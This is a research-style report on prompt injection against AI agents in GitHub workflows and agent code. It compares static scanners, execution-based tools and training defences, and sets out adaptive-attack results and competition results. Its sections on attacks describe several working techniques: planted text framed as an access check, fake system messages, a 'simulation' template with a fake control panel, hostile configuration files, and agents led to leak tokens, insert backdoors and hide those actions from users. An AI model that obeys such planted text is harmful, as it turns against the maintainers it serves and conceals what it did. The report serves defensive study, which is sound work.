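Rule 4 can produce false reports, because a model sometimes ignores part of its prompt. Assuming that untrusted text in the prompt never affects the answer would be worse for security. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep treat a model's answer as opaque and never mark it as a source of untrusted data, so they miss every flow through the model.

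To measure how often the cautious assumption produces false reports, the team collected 353 pairs from 62 Python files, each pairing a value inserted into a prompt with a dangerous operation in the same file. Three reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the value could influence what reached the operation in 110 pairs. Reporting every pair catches all 110, but only 31.2 per cent of the reports are correct.

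That percentage overstates the error that Rule 4 introduces. Reporting every pair assumes that the value affects the answer and that the answer reaches the operation, but Rule 5 requires a path from the answer to the operation. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the first assumption separately, on calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, and found that between 12 and 14 per cent of the inserted values had no visible effect on the answer. Rule 4's assumption that a stranger's text affects what the model writes is therefore usually correct.

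How much that matters depends on the kind of answer the model gives. In the Python files, attacker-influenced content could reach the dangerous operation in 7 of 8 pairs where the model wrote shell commands and 52 of 61 where it wrote program code. The same was true of only 4 of 20 pairs where the model answered yes or no and 4 of 26 where it chose a category, as a labeller does. These samples are small, and the rates also depend on what each program did with the answer. Still, they support the team's suggestion that tools prioritize findings where a model writes code or commands.

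*Sightline* also describes a way to remove some of the false flows. The software learns from labelled examples to identify which parts of the prompt affected the answer. It does this using the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much the model draws on each part. When set to miss about 1 per cent of real flows, the software removed 43.9 to 65.6 per cent of the false ones, depending on the model.

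The method needs a recorded call, and an analyser that reads only the workflow file does not have one. A recording would also need careful interpretation, because the model might ignore the body of an ordinary issue but act on a hostile one. The 1 per cent rate is an average that holds when new calls resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker has good reason to write something different. No attack got past the safeguard in the team's own test with an agent, so the method may be more useful for monitoring running agents than for approving a workflow in advance.

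### Typed outputs and lists of allowed values

If a workflow checks the model's answer, the analysis could justifiably drop a path without guessing how the model behaves. Wang and colleagues advise developers to use validated sets of labels or strict types instead of free text, but every sanitizer in their published list restricts who can start the workflow.

The Codex labeller shows why an analyser can't accept just any check. The workflow required Codex to return an object containing a list of strings, and the script confirmed that the answer contained a list, but neither check limited what the strings could be. The workflow described the answer in JSON Schema, which also lets an author list the permitted values. If the 24 labels from the prompt were listed in the schema, or in a check in the second job, an analyser could establish that no other label gets through. The second job is safer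 because it runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter.

Whether the list is a sanitizer would still depend on the sink. A short list of plain words is safe to insert into a shell script, but it is safe for labelling only if none of the labels records an approval or starts another workflow. A number is also safe in a shell script, but in Google's triage workflow a valid issue number let a stranger relabel someone else's issue. An analyser would therefore have to record what the stranger can still choose, such as any text, any number or an item from a known list, instead of only marking each value as tainted or clean. CodeQL already does something similar on a small scale when it takes into account that a branch label cannot contain a line break.

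Checking the agent's answer can remove only the Prompt-to-Script finding. The Prompt-to-Agent finding remains because the agent may have misused its tools before returning a valid label.

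## Which defects does static analysis catch reliably?

An analyser can report a safe workflow or miss an unsafe one. Its precision is the share of its reports that are real defects, and its recall is the share of all real defects that it reports. Researchers can measure precision by checking the reports, but recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the defects the analyser missed.

*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compared nine scanners on ordinary workflow defects, which involve no model. Wang and colleagues tested TaintAWI against four other tools on workflows that use AI. In both studies, simple tools did best when the defect was visible in one place. TaintAWI also traced longer flows with few false reports, but nobody has measured its recall. A tool that reads only the workflow file cannot catch some kinds of defect,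 because the outside text or the fault is somewhere else.

| Defect | Does static analysis find it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Script injection from event fields | Often, if the field appears in the script itself | Semgrep found 8 of 14 injection flaws in the sample that Fares and colleagues labelled |
| Privileged trigger that checks out a stranger's code | Probably, in its usual form | Semgrep found 1 of 3 privileged-trigger flaws in the same sample, which is too few for a rate |
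| Outside text placed directly in a prompt | Usually | Four tools each found 64 to 76 per cent of the 103 Prompt-to-Agent defects that Wang and colleagues confirmed |
| Flow to a prompt through variables, steps and jobs | Only if the tool follows values between them | TaintAWI lost 14 of the 103 when it could not follow values between steps and jobs |
| Prompt-to-Script flow | Yes, with rules for model output, but recall is unknown | TaintAWI found 419, and the other four tools found none |
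| Text the agent fetches at run time | No | No measurement, but the fetch is outside the workflow file |
| Stranger's configuration file | Not directly, though a rule could report the risky checkout | No measurement |
| Fault inside the harness | Not from the workflow file | No measurement |

### Ordinary defects in workflows

Fares and colleagues collected 2,722 workflows from popular repositories of nine large technology companies and ran each scanner with its default settings. Scorecard, which rates a repository's general security practices, made 5 injection reports, poutine 107, Semgrep 255 and zizmor 1,778. Much of the difference comes from what each rule matches. zizmor reports any GitHub expression inserted where code will run, while poutine checks for a few high-risk patterns.

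Two members of the team labelled 54 of the workflows by hand to see which reports were right, and a third settled disagreements. Only 14 of the 448 weaknesses they found were injection flaws, and those were in five workflows. Semgrep found 8 of the 14 and made 3 false reports, for a recall of 57 per cent and a precision of 73 per cent. actionlint, which mainly checks a workflow's syntax, found none of them.

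The study scores zizmor, poutine and Scorecard on injection, privileged triggers and excessive permissions combined. The sample contained 52 of these weaknesses, 35 of them excessive permissions. zizmor found 71 per cent of the 52, but more than half of its reports were false positives. Scorecard had a recall of 60 per cent and a precision of 61 per cent. Those figures must come almost entirely from excessive permissions, because Scorecard reported only 5 injection flaws and 16 privileged triggers across all 2,722 workflows.

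poutine found about 2 of the 52. Fares and colleagues nevertheless recommend poutine and actionlint as the basic set for every project, because one covers security patterns and the other covers syntax. On their own sample, that pair would have missed at least 12 of the 14 injection flaws.

All these figures are rough because the team compared the number of reports with the number of confirmed defects in each workflow, so a false report could offset a missed defect. The team also counted values typed by someone starting a workflow by hand as injection, although a stranger cannot start a workflow that way on GitHub. A stranger's pull request title inserted straight into a script, as at Nx, is about the simplest pattern for a rule to match, but the team did not report that case separately.

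The comparison also provides little evidence about data-flow analysis. It left out CodeQL because the component that reads workflow files is not open source, and ARGUS, an academic taint analyser, because its developers had not updated it for more than two years. Both follow values between steps, so they might find injection flaws that the nine scanners miss. The scanner versions date from the first half of 2025, and their rules may have changed since.

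There is even less evidence on privileged triggers. Semgrep and Scorecard both check for `pull_request_target` combined with a checkout of the pull request's code, and all but one of their reports matched. In that case, the workflow used a conditional expression to select what to check out, which Semgrep's rule did not match. zizmor reports the trigger whether or not the workflow then does anything risky.

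Semgrep found one of the three privileged-trigger flaws in the labelled sample, with no false positives. But the category also covers workflows that never check out a stranger's code, such as one in the React repository that uses a secret to send a pull request's text to a chat service. The result therefore doesn't show how often a scanner misses workflows that do check out such code.

Scanners were much better at finding unpinned dependencies, which are actions that a workflow refers to by a tag or branch whose contents can change. A small tool called scharf found 90 per cent of the 330 in the sample, with 99 per cent precision. It can detect an unpinned action from a single line, without information about who can start the workflow or where a value came from.

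### TaintAWI's results

TaintAWI reported 519 potential defects in 13,392 workflows. Wang and colleagues reviewed every report by hand and judged that a stranger could exploit 496 of them, a precision of 95.6 per cent. The 496 include 103 Prompt-to-Agent defects and 419 Prompt-to-Script defects, with 26 workflows in both groups. Other people had already reported 153 of these, and the remaining 343 were new.

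The precision figure depends on the team's own judgement, but maintainers' replies offer some outside confirmation. The team formally reported 85 of the new cases and received 26 replies. Maintainers accepted or fixed the defect in 24 of them, and OpenAI and Google acknowledged the other two. Maintainers who disagreed may have been less likely to reply.

Copied files had little effect on the precision figure, although 93 of the 519 reports concern the old version of GitHub's summary template. Counting the template once gives a precision of about 95 per cent, assuming that all 93 copies were exploitable.

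GitHub's AI inference action, which calls a model without tools, accounted for 393 of the 496 defects, although only 795 workflows in the collection used it. Anthropic's Claude Code action appeared in 5,212 workflows and accounted for 13 defects. Unlike Anthropic's action, the inference action does not check who calls it.

The next table compares TaintAWI with the other four tools. The second column counts every workflow a tool reported, and the last two count only confirmed defects.

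| Tool | Workflows reported | Prompt-to-Agent defects found (of 103) | Prompt-to-Script defects found (of 419) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaintAWI | 519 | 103 | 419 |
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 0 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 0 |
| Aikido's OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 | 0 |
| ARGUS | 831 | 66 | 0 |

Prompt Injection Scanner identifies AI steps by keywords and checks their inputs for untrusted expressions. Aikido's rules match untrusted expressions in prompt fields and some risky settings for Claude Code. CodeQL and ARGUS trace data, but neither has a built-in list of AI actions, so Wang and colleagues gave them TaintAWI's list of prompt inputs.

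CodeQL and ARGUS ran without the list of model outputs and without the rule that a tainted prompt taints the answer. The TaintAWI paper describes these additions as the tool's main contribution. The zeros in the last column therefore show that an ordinary analyser needs additions like these, but not that TaintAWI would beat another taint analyser that had the same ones.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of TaintAWI one at a time and reran it on the confirmed cases. Without the rule that marks the model's answer as tainted, it found all 103 Prompt-to-Agent defects but no Prompt-to-Script defects. When it could not follow values between steps, jobs and reusable workflows, it again found no Prompt-to-Script defects, because one step normally outputs the model's answer and a script in another step uses it. It still found 89 of the Prompt-to-Agent defects, which helps explain why simple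 pattern rules do fairly well on them.

Many flows also pass through scripts, and TaintAWI found only 442 of the 496 defects without its analysis of shell scripts and embedded JavaScript. Removing its guard checks, which work out who can start a workflow, lost no defects but raised the number of reports from 519 to 881. That would have cut precision to about 56 per cent, so much of TaintAWI's accuracy depends on these checks.

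### How many defects does TaintAWI miss?

TaintAWI was certain to score 496 out of 496, because Wang and colleagues took the list of known defects from its own reports. If another tool found a real defect that TaintAWI had missed, that tool got no credit, because the defect wasn't on the list.

As a partial check, the team randomly sampled 100 reports from each of the other four tools, all from workflows that TaintAWI had not reported. They found real defects in 13 of the 400. TaintAWI had missed them mainly because its catalogue or its list of dangerous operations was incomplete, or because it could not follow a value through a script.

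The four tools made between about 2,000 reports that TaintAWI did not, if they mostly reported the same workflows, and about 5,800, if they never overlapped. At a rate of 13 in 400, or about 3 per cent, TaintAWI would have missed roughly 65 to 190 defects. On that basis, it found between about 70 and 90 per cent of the defects that at least one of the five tools reported. This is a rough estimate, because the team does not give a separate rate for each tool.

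Recall over all defects must be lower if some defects went unreported by every tool. This matters most for Prompt-to-Script defects. Only TaintAWI checks for them, so a sample of the other tools' reports would rarely include one that it had missed.

### Agent application code

Developers also build agents as ordinary programs, often in Python, and several tools analyse that code. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes two earlier tools. TaintP2X statically traces model-generated values towards sensitive operations, much as TaintAWI does in workflows. AgentFuzz runs the agent and searches for prompts that trigger this kind of flaw, so each flaw it finds comes with an input that demonstrates it.

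*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reports the highest scores. Its static analyser treats function parameters and model replies as untrusted, then checks whether they can reach an operation such as running a command. It gives higher confidence scores to findings in functions that the agent can call as tools. On a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 flaws, the analyser found 40 and made 6 false reports, for a recall of 95 per cent and a precision of 87 per cent. The general-purpose scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11 of the flaws, respectively, and made no false reports.

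The benchmark favours Agent Audit, since the same team built both. Twelve of the 42 flaws are exposed credentials, and ten are unsafe settings for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Semgrep found only one of the credentials and has no rules for the protocol's settings. Agent Audit found all 19 flaws in the category covering injection and running an attacker's code. However, it follows a value only within a single function, and real programs often pass a model's answer between functions before using it.

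Cui started from real programs instead. His example is three agent tools that all run a system command. The first passes on whatever the agent supplies, the second replaces it with a fixed value, and the third checks it against a list of permitted values. An analyser that looks only for the dangerous operation would report all three the same way. Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, also records where the value came from and any check it found along the way.

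AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 repositories. It found a possible flow from an input to 9,821 of them (41 per cent) and a possible guard on 3,075 (13 per cent). These findings are places for a reviewer to look, not confirmed defects. Cui reproduced 22 of the behaviours and classed one as a confirmed vulnerability and one as a likely vulnerability awaiting disclosure. In the other 20, a guard prevented harm under the conditions he tested.

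Those 22 cases were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the other operations. But they suggest that a path to a dangerous operation is weak evidence of a vulnerability unless someone also checks the guards. In nine further cases, AgentSecGraph's output kept 91 per cent of the context that a reviewer would want, including all five guards. A list of operations alone kept 20 per cent and none of the guards. These percentages measure how useful a report is to a reviewer, and Cui gives no precision or recall for finding vulnerabilities.

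### Does it help to pass only the issue's number?

Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to pass only the issue's number. If a maintainer does this, TaintAWI reports nothing, but the stranger's text still enters the model's context when the agent fetches the issue. RyotaK and Aikido both attacked Claude successfully in this setup.

The advice may still help, because a narrow command for fetching issues gives an attacker little to exploit if the agent has no other tools. Wang and colleagues did not compare the same attack with and without this restriction, so the size of any benefit is unclear.

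The change can also mislead a maintainer who relies on the scanner, because the warning disappears while much of the risk remains. An analyser could avoid this with a cruder rule, reporting any agent that a stranger can start and that has a tool for reading issues, comments or pull requests, whatever its prompt contains. That would flag nearly every public labelling workflow. The reports would be accurate, since all those agents read strangers' text, but they would not help a maintainer tell a well-restricted workflow from a dangerous one.

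### Configuration files and faults in the harness

A stranger's configuration file also reaches the agent without passing through the workflow's prompt. TaintAWI starts from event fields, so it does not mark the contents of downloaded files as tainted.

A rule could instead report any workflow that downloads a pull request and then starts an agent in the same folder. Under `pull_request_target`, existing rules for risky checkouts would already catch some of these workflows. Under `pull_request`, downloading the proposed code is normal, and only the agent makes it risky. To tell which files matter, the rule would also need a list of everything each harness loads as instructions. Isbarov and colleagues point out that vendors keep adding to that list. For example, Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files.

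Faults in the harness are even harder to catch by analyzing workflow files, because the harness is a separate program. A workflow file can look correct even if the harness leaves a file-reading tool outside its sandbox or ignores its list of permitted commands. Wang and colleagues exclude such faults from their study. Static analysis of the harness's own code might find some of them, but Microsoft and Novee found theirs by studying and testing the harness.

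### Running the workflow as well

Fendley and colleagues argue for combining static analysis with execution. Their tool, JAW, first checks whether a stranger could cause a workflow to reach its agent, then runs the workflow to determine what the model receives and what the agent can do.

In the static stage, JAW builds a graph of the workflow's steps. Each connection *e* between steps has a condition γ<sub>*e*</sub> that must hold for the workflow to continue that way. A path through *n* connections is feasible if values exist that make all its conditions true together:

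Φ = γ<sub>1</sub> ∧ γ<sub>2</sub> ∧ … ∧ γ<sub>*n*</sub>

JAW evaluates each condition with the values that the workflow would have at that point. In Google's Gemini workflow, one condition is that the comment begins with the agent's name. A constraint solver then searches for values that satisfy the conditions. It can change only the fields that a stranger controls, not secrets, the maintainers' settings or their approvals. If the answer depends on code that JAW cannot interpret, JAW labels the path as unknown.

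The conditions on one path may come from a workflow file, a shell script and an action's JavaScript code, often in different repositories. JAW translates them into a common form so that the solver can process them together, then produces an input that should satisfy them all. TaintAWI also checks conditions, but mainly to recognise guards that block untrusted users.

If the solver succeeds, JAW turns its values into a test event, such as a new comment, and puts a unique marker in each field that a stranger controls. It runs the workflow in a private test repository with fake secrets, follows the markers through the scripts and programs, and intercepts the request to the model. The request shows how much of the stranger's text arrived and what the workflow placed around it, including any warning that the text is untrusted. JAW also marks text that the agent fetches through GitHub's interface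 or a tool, so it can follow the flow even when the workflow passes only an issue's number, a case that TaintAWI misses.

JAW then tests the agent's tools by replacing the model's reply with a tool call and recording whether the harness carries it out. A model might refuse a dangerous request in one test and accept it in another, but this method shows what the harness would allow in either case. It could reveal that a harness ignores its list of permitted commands, which no analysis of the workflow file would show.

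Execution takes much longer than static analysis. JAW's static stage averaged 52 seconds per workflow, and the tracing and tool tests took another 481 seconds and cost $0.62 in model fees. TaintAWI averaged 0.054 seconds per workflow. A project could run a tool like TaintAWI on every change and save a tool like JAW for workflows that hold valuable credentials.

### Why JAW's count is so much higher

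Fendley and colleagues found 4,174 GitHub workflows that an attacker could hijack, and TaintAWI found 496. Each figure is 3.7 per cent of the workflows collected, but this is a coincidence, because the collections were chosen differently. TaintAWI's contained only workflows that call an AI action by name. Fendley and colleagues took 112,568 workflows from repositories with a recent commit, whether or not the workflows used AI.

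The two teams also counted different defects. JAW looks for agents that an attacker can use against their owners. Most of TaintAWI's 496 cases involve GitHub's inference action, which has no tools, so it probably falls outside JAW's definition. TaintAWI's 103 Prompt-to-Agent defects are a closer match, and using that figure instead makes the gap even larger.

JAW's definition also includes indirect triggering, text that an agent fetches for itself, and agents that a script starts directly, all of which TaintAWI's results leave out.

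Neither collection covers all of GitHub. According to Isbarov and colleagues, a search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to the Claude Code action, nearly six times as many as in TaintAWI's collection. Some of that difference may come from growth during the year.

Fendley and colleagues do not divide the 4,174 by type of trigger or source of text, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. They also do not report precision. JAW confirms a new vulnerability by carrying out a successful trial attack, which is stronger evidence than a judgement based on reading the workflow. But the trials ran on the team's own machines, with fake secrets already in place. Some of the original repositories may not hold the credential the attack needs, and GitHub may withhold it from a run a stranger starts.

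### Simulated runners

Isbarov and colleagues tested whether a simulator, which would be cheaper than a real run, could give the same answer. They used AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, three test suites that give an agent imitation tools and record how it uses them. They wrote ten attack tasks for automated workflows. Six depend on something that exists only on a real runner, such as the token that GitHub's checkout action leaves in a file. Two should work in a simulator but fail on GitHub, where the sandbox hides a variable or blocks an outgoing connection. The other two should give the same result in both.

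The team combined the tasks with five models and two jobs for the agent, reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed test. This gave 69 cases that all three simulators could represent and that had a matching result from GitHub. The attack succeeded on GitHub in 14 cases and failed in 55.

| Simulator | Successful attacks predicted (of 14) | Failed attacks predicted to succeed (of 55) | Agreement with GitHub |
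|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail. Their predictions matched the results on GitHub more often than AgentDojo's did, but only because most of the attacks failed. They scored 79.7 per cent, the same as a program that always output "safe".

The simulators often missed attacks because the imitation shell had nothing to steal. For example, if an agent followed a stranger's instruction to look up the checkout token, the shell would return an empty result and the simulator would record a failed attack, even though the agent had done what the attacker wanted. On GitHub, the same action would have exposed a working token.

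The exact rates depend on the choice of tasks, most of which Isbarov and colleagues designed around features that simulators lack. The 69 cases also come from only ten tasks, so they are not independent tests. The researchers do not blame the simulators, whose developers never meant them to model a runner. They expect adding a runner's files and settings to narrow the gap.

Running an attack can also give a misleading result if the test uses the wrong account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested attacking through a failed test's log, and Isbarov and colleagues did not discover that GitHub blocks this attack for outsiders until they repeated it from an outsider's fork.

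## Can a model be trained or told to treat outside text only as data?

A scanner can detect that a stranger's text reaches a prompt, but it can't predict what the model will do with it. Developers try to make models ignore instructions in outside text through careful prompting or training. These methods lower the success rate of attacks, and for some models it had fallen a long way by mid-2026. But none of them guarantees that a model will treat outside text only as data, the way quoting a variable does in a shell.

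### Why a marked boundary does not bind the model

A harness can reliably mark where a stranger's text begins. Most chat models receive a conversation as a series of messages, each with a role such as system (the developer's standing instructions), user or tool. Reserved tokens mark the start of each message. If the harness removes those tokens from outside text, a stranger cannot insert a real message boundary.

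A model passes every token in its prompt through the same network to predict the next one. Role markers are just part of that input, so their effect depends on what the model learned in training. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, traces prompt injection vulnerability to this shared context. An attacker's text competes with the developer's instructions for the model's attention and can imitate them.

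A perfect separation would also stop many agents from doing their jobs. A maintainer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it to follow the steps in the bug report. Even the labelling agent should choose "documentation" if the stranger writes that the manual is wrong. The survey calls such jobs context-dependent tasks, because the user has authorised the agent to base its actions on what it finds. Other examples are following a project's configuration file and taking one of two actions depending on a file's contents.

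A rule against acting on outside text would make all these tasks impossible. The agent needs a looser rule that lets it act on outside text only in ways the user would want, but prompts rarely say exactly what those ways are. In the attack Jha reported, the late comment contained only a value of the kind the maintainer had asked Claude to copy.

Wang, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of five kinds of context-dependent task and tested eight defences. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Defences that filter or reword text cost little to run but failed against more sophisticated attacks. Some that control the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, and others refused so early that the agent could not finish complex tasks. The survey also found that many defences score well on older benchmarks by suppressing outside text. Those benchmarks put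 the whole task in the user's prompt, so an agent loses little by ignoring outside text.

### The case against the SQL comparison

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, but David C warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, that comparing the two can lead experienced web developers to choose the wrong defences. SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query, which keeps values separate from commands. Developers who think prompt injection is the same kind of flaw may expect a similar fix.

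A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, and David C sees three defenses as attempts to add one from outside: detecting attacks, training the model to prefer certain instructions, and marking the data. He concludes that, unlike SQL injection, prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Its owner can only make confusion rarer and less harmful. If the remaining risk is too high, he writes, a language model may not be suitable for the task.

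This argument applies to current models and doesn't prove that nobody could build one that enforces the boundary. It also doesn't rule out partial defences. David C recommends marking outside text because it makes attacks harder, but he warns against filters that block known phrases and against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. He also advises logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack in progress because attackers usually have to refine their attacks.

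He worries more about a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection, as companies add language models to most of their software. SQL injection was known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protection.

### Warnings, delimiters and spotlighting

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Early ones added a short instruction, such as a statement that browsing was disabled, and attackers learned to add a statement that it was enabled. Developers then put delimiters around outside text and told the model to treat everything between them as data. In a related method called prompt sandwiching, the harness repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the outside text does not come last.

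Spotlighting, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2024, makes it easier for a model to distinguish outside text from the developer's instructions. The simplest version puts delimiters around the outside text. Another inserts a special character between all its words, marking it throughout. In the strongest version, the harness encodes the text, for example in base64, and instructs the model to decode it but follow no instructions inside. The encoded text looks nothing like the developer's instructions, and whoever wrote it cannot fake the end of the marked section.

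Encoding works only if the model can decode the text accurately. Once decoded, what the stranger wrote can still influence the model. No version of spotlighting changes the model, so a maintainer can use it with any vendor's agent whose prompt they control.

### Training on structured queries and preferences

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and three colleagues published in 2024, combines a marked boundary with training. Ordinary software puts the user's instruction and the outside text into separate sections marked by reserved tokens, and removes any such tokens from the outside text. The researchers then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on chosen examples. In some of these, the outside text contains a planted instruction, and the correct answer carries out the user's task and ignores the planted one. This teaches the model to treat only the first section as instructions.

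SecAlign, a later method from an overlapping team, also shows the model what to avoid. Each training example has a prompt *x* with an injection and two possible answers. The preferred answer *y*<sup>+</sup> follows the user's instruction, and the rejected answer *y*<sup>−</sup> follows the injected one. Training minimises this loss:

*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*<sup>+</sup>|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>+</sup>|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*<sup>−</sup>|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>−</sup>|*x*)] )

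Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the original model gave it. The constant β scales the comparison, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The model learns to resist injection only from the examples, so its resistance to an unfamiliar attack depends on how well it generalises. In 2025 Meta released models trained this way under the name Meta SecAlign.

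### Training on an order of authority

StruQ separates text into instructions and data, but an agent has more than two sources of text. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI therefore proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool results. They trained a model to answer as if it had never seen a lower-ranking message that conflicted with a higher-ranking one, and to follow both when they did not conflict. This suits context-dependent tasks better than a ban on instructions in data, but the model has to judge whether a request in outside text conflicts with what the user wants.

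The hierarchy protects a workflow only if the harness gives each text the right rank. When a workflow inserts an issue's title into the prompt through an expression, the title arrives in the same message as the maintainer's instructions and shares their rank. If the agent fetches the issue itself, the title arrives as a tool result, which ranks lower. That is a reason to pass only the issue's number, although researchers have successfully attacked agents set up that way. A stranger's CLAUDE.md gets a higher rank than it should because Claude Code sends the file as a user message. This may help explain why attacks through configuration files so often succeeded in GitInject where attacks through ordinary text failed.

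### When attackers adapt to the defence

Researchers usually test a proposed defence on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against such adaptive attacks, some aimed at jailbreaking and others at prompt injection. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one member, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped create StruQ.

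To test most of the injection defences, the team ran an automated search for attacks on 80 test cases from AgentDojo. A language model was given earlier attempts and the agent's responses, and it proposed new versions of the attack eight at a time. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, and the search kept a varied set of promising ones to build on. The team set no tight limit on computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how much computation was needed to break it.

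| Defence | Success rate of fixed attacks | Success rate of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

The successful texts rarely told the agent to forget its instructions. One presented the attacker's task as an access check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, did not stop this attack because the agent was still trying to fulfil that request.

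The attacker had an easier task against StruQ, since it only had to make the model print a fixed phrase. The team trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case and succeeded in every case. Many of its attacks imitated a system message. StruQ's software had kept the reserved tokens out of the outside text, but the model also responded to wording that sounded like a system message.

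Nasr and colleagues describe the version of spotlighting they tested as one that uses delimiters, so they did not directly test marking every word or encoding the text. The search also used the agent's response to each attempt, which most strangers would not have. But a stranger can get similar feedback by copying a public workflow into their own repository and practising there, as Aikido did with Google's.

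Separate detectors did little better. The search beat three of the four detectors more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) reports that a detector he designed caught 19 of 20 attacks, but caught none after he reworded them using his knowledge of how it worked. In another of his tests, the full set of detectors caught 20 attacks that had all evaded one detector, but he had adapted the attacks only to that detector.

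Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, only some of which had a defence. Participants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching, though they did not know a defence might be present.

Most individual submissions failed. Against Grok 4, 14.3 per cent succeeded without prompt sandwiching and 7.8 per cent with it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, the rate rose from 5.3 per cent without sandwiching to 12.0 per cent with it. The 95 per cent in the table is much higher because it counts the cases in which the search eventually found an attack that worked, while the contest's rates count individual submissions. A defence that stops nine attempts in ten can therefore still fail in nearly every case if the attacker keeps trying.

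### A competition against thirteen models

A larger competition tested the models' own training, without added defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes and sponsorship from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute.

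Participants wrote text for a place that an attacker might control, such as an email, a code comment or a pull request's description. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user. A program checked the action, and in most scenarios a language model judged whether the agent's final reply revealed it. The harmful action always resembled the agent's real work. For example, an attack on an agent asked to fix a bug might aim to make it insert a backdoor.

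Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding scenarios had the lowest average rate, 2.5 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for agents that used tools such as email and shopping services. Rates differed widely between models of similar general ability, which suggests that the developer's training matters more than ability. Meta's SecAlign model was among those with downloadable weights, which were generally less robust than Claude and GPT, so its specialised training did not put it ahead of them.

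Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to cause. A stranger would usually have to find this out. But the requirement to hide the action lowered the rates, and an attacker doesn't need to hide anything when nobody is watching the workflow. Without that requirement, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1 to 3 per cent. Most models ran with extended reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to attack, since Kimi K2 resisted somewhat better with it on.

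Successful attacks on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Some attacks also worked across scenarios and models. One template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation and offered it a fake control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### Results for models released in 2026

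Developers have since trained models against attacks that change. In December 2025, OpenAI gave its Atlas browser an adversarially trained model after internal testing found a new class of injections, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). OpenAI still expected the problem to persist. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training produced meaningful robustness only when it kept searching for new attacks instead of using a fixed list, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

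The system cards Anthropic publishes with its models report prompt injection results separately for each setting. VentureBeat summarised the card for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Section 8*, part of an online summary, covers the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026) reported the coding results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Model and release | Setting | Attempts | Successful attacks |
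|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Coding | 1 | 0.03%, or 0.0% with extended thinking |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Graphical interface | 1 | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8, compared in June 2026 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
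| Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The attacks in the last two rows were adaptive. The coding test of Mythos Preview used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns which attacks work. On ART, a benchmark that grew out of an earlier public competition, single attempts against Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time. In a test of web browsing, attackers got through Mythos Preview's defences in one of 148 environments, or 0.68 per cent, compared with 80.41 per cent for Opus 4.6. With added safeguards, they got through in none.

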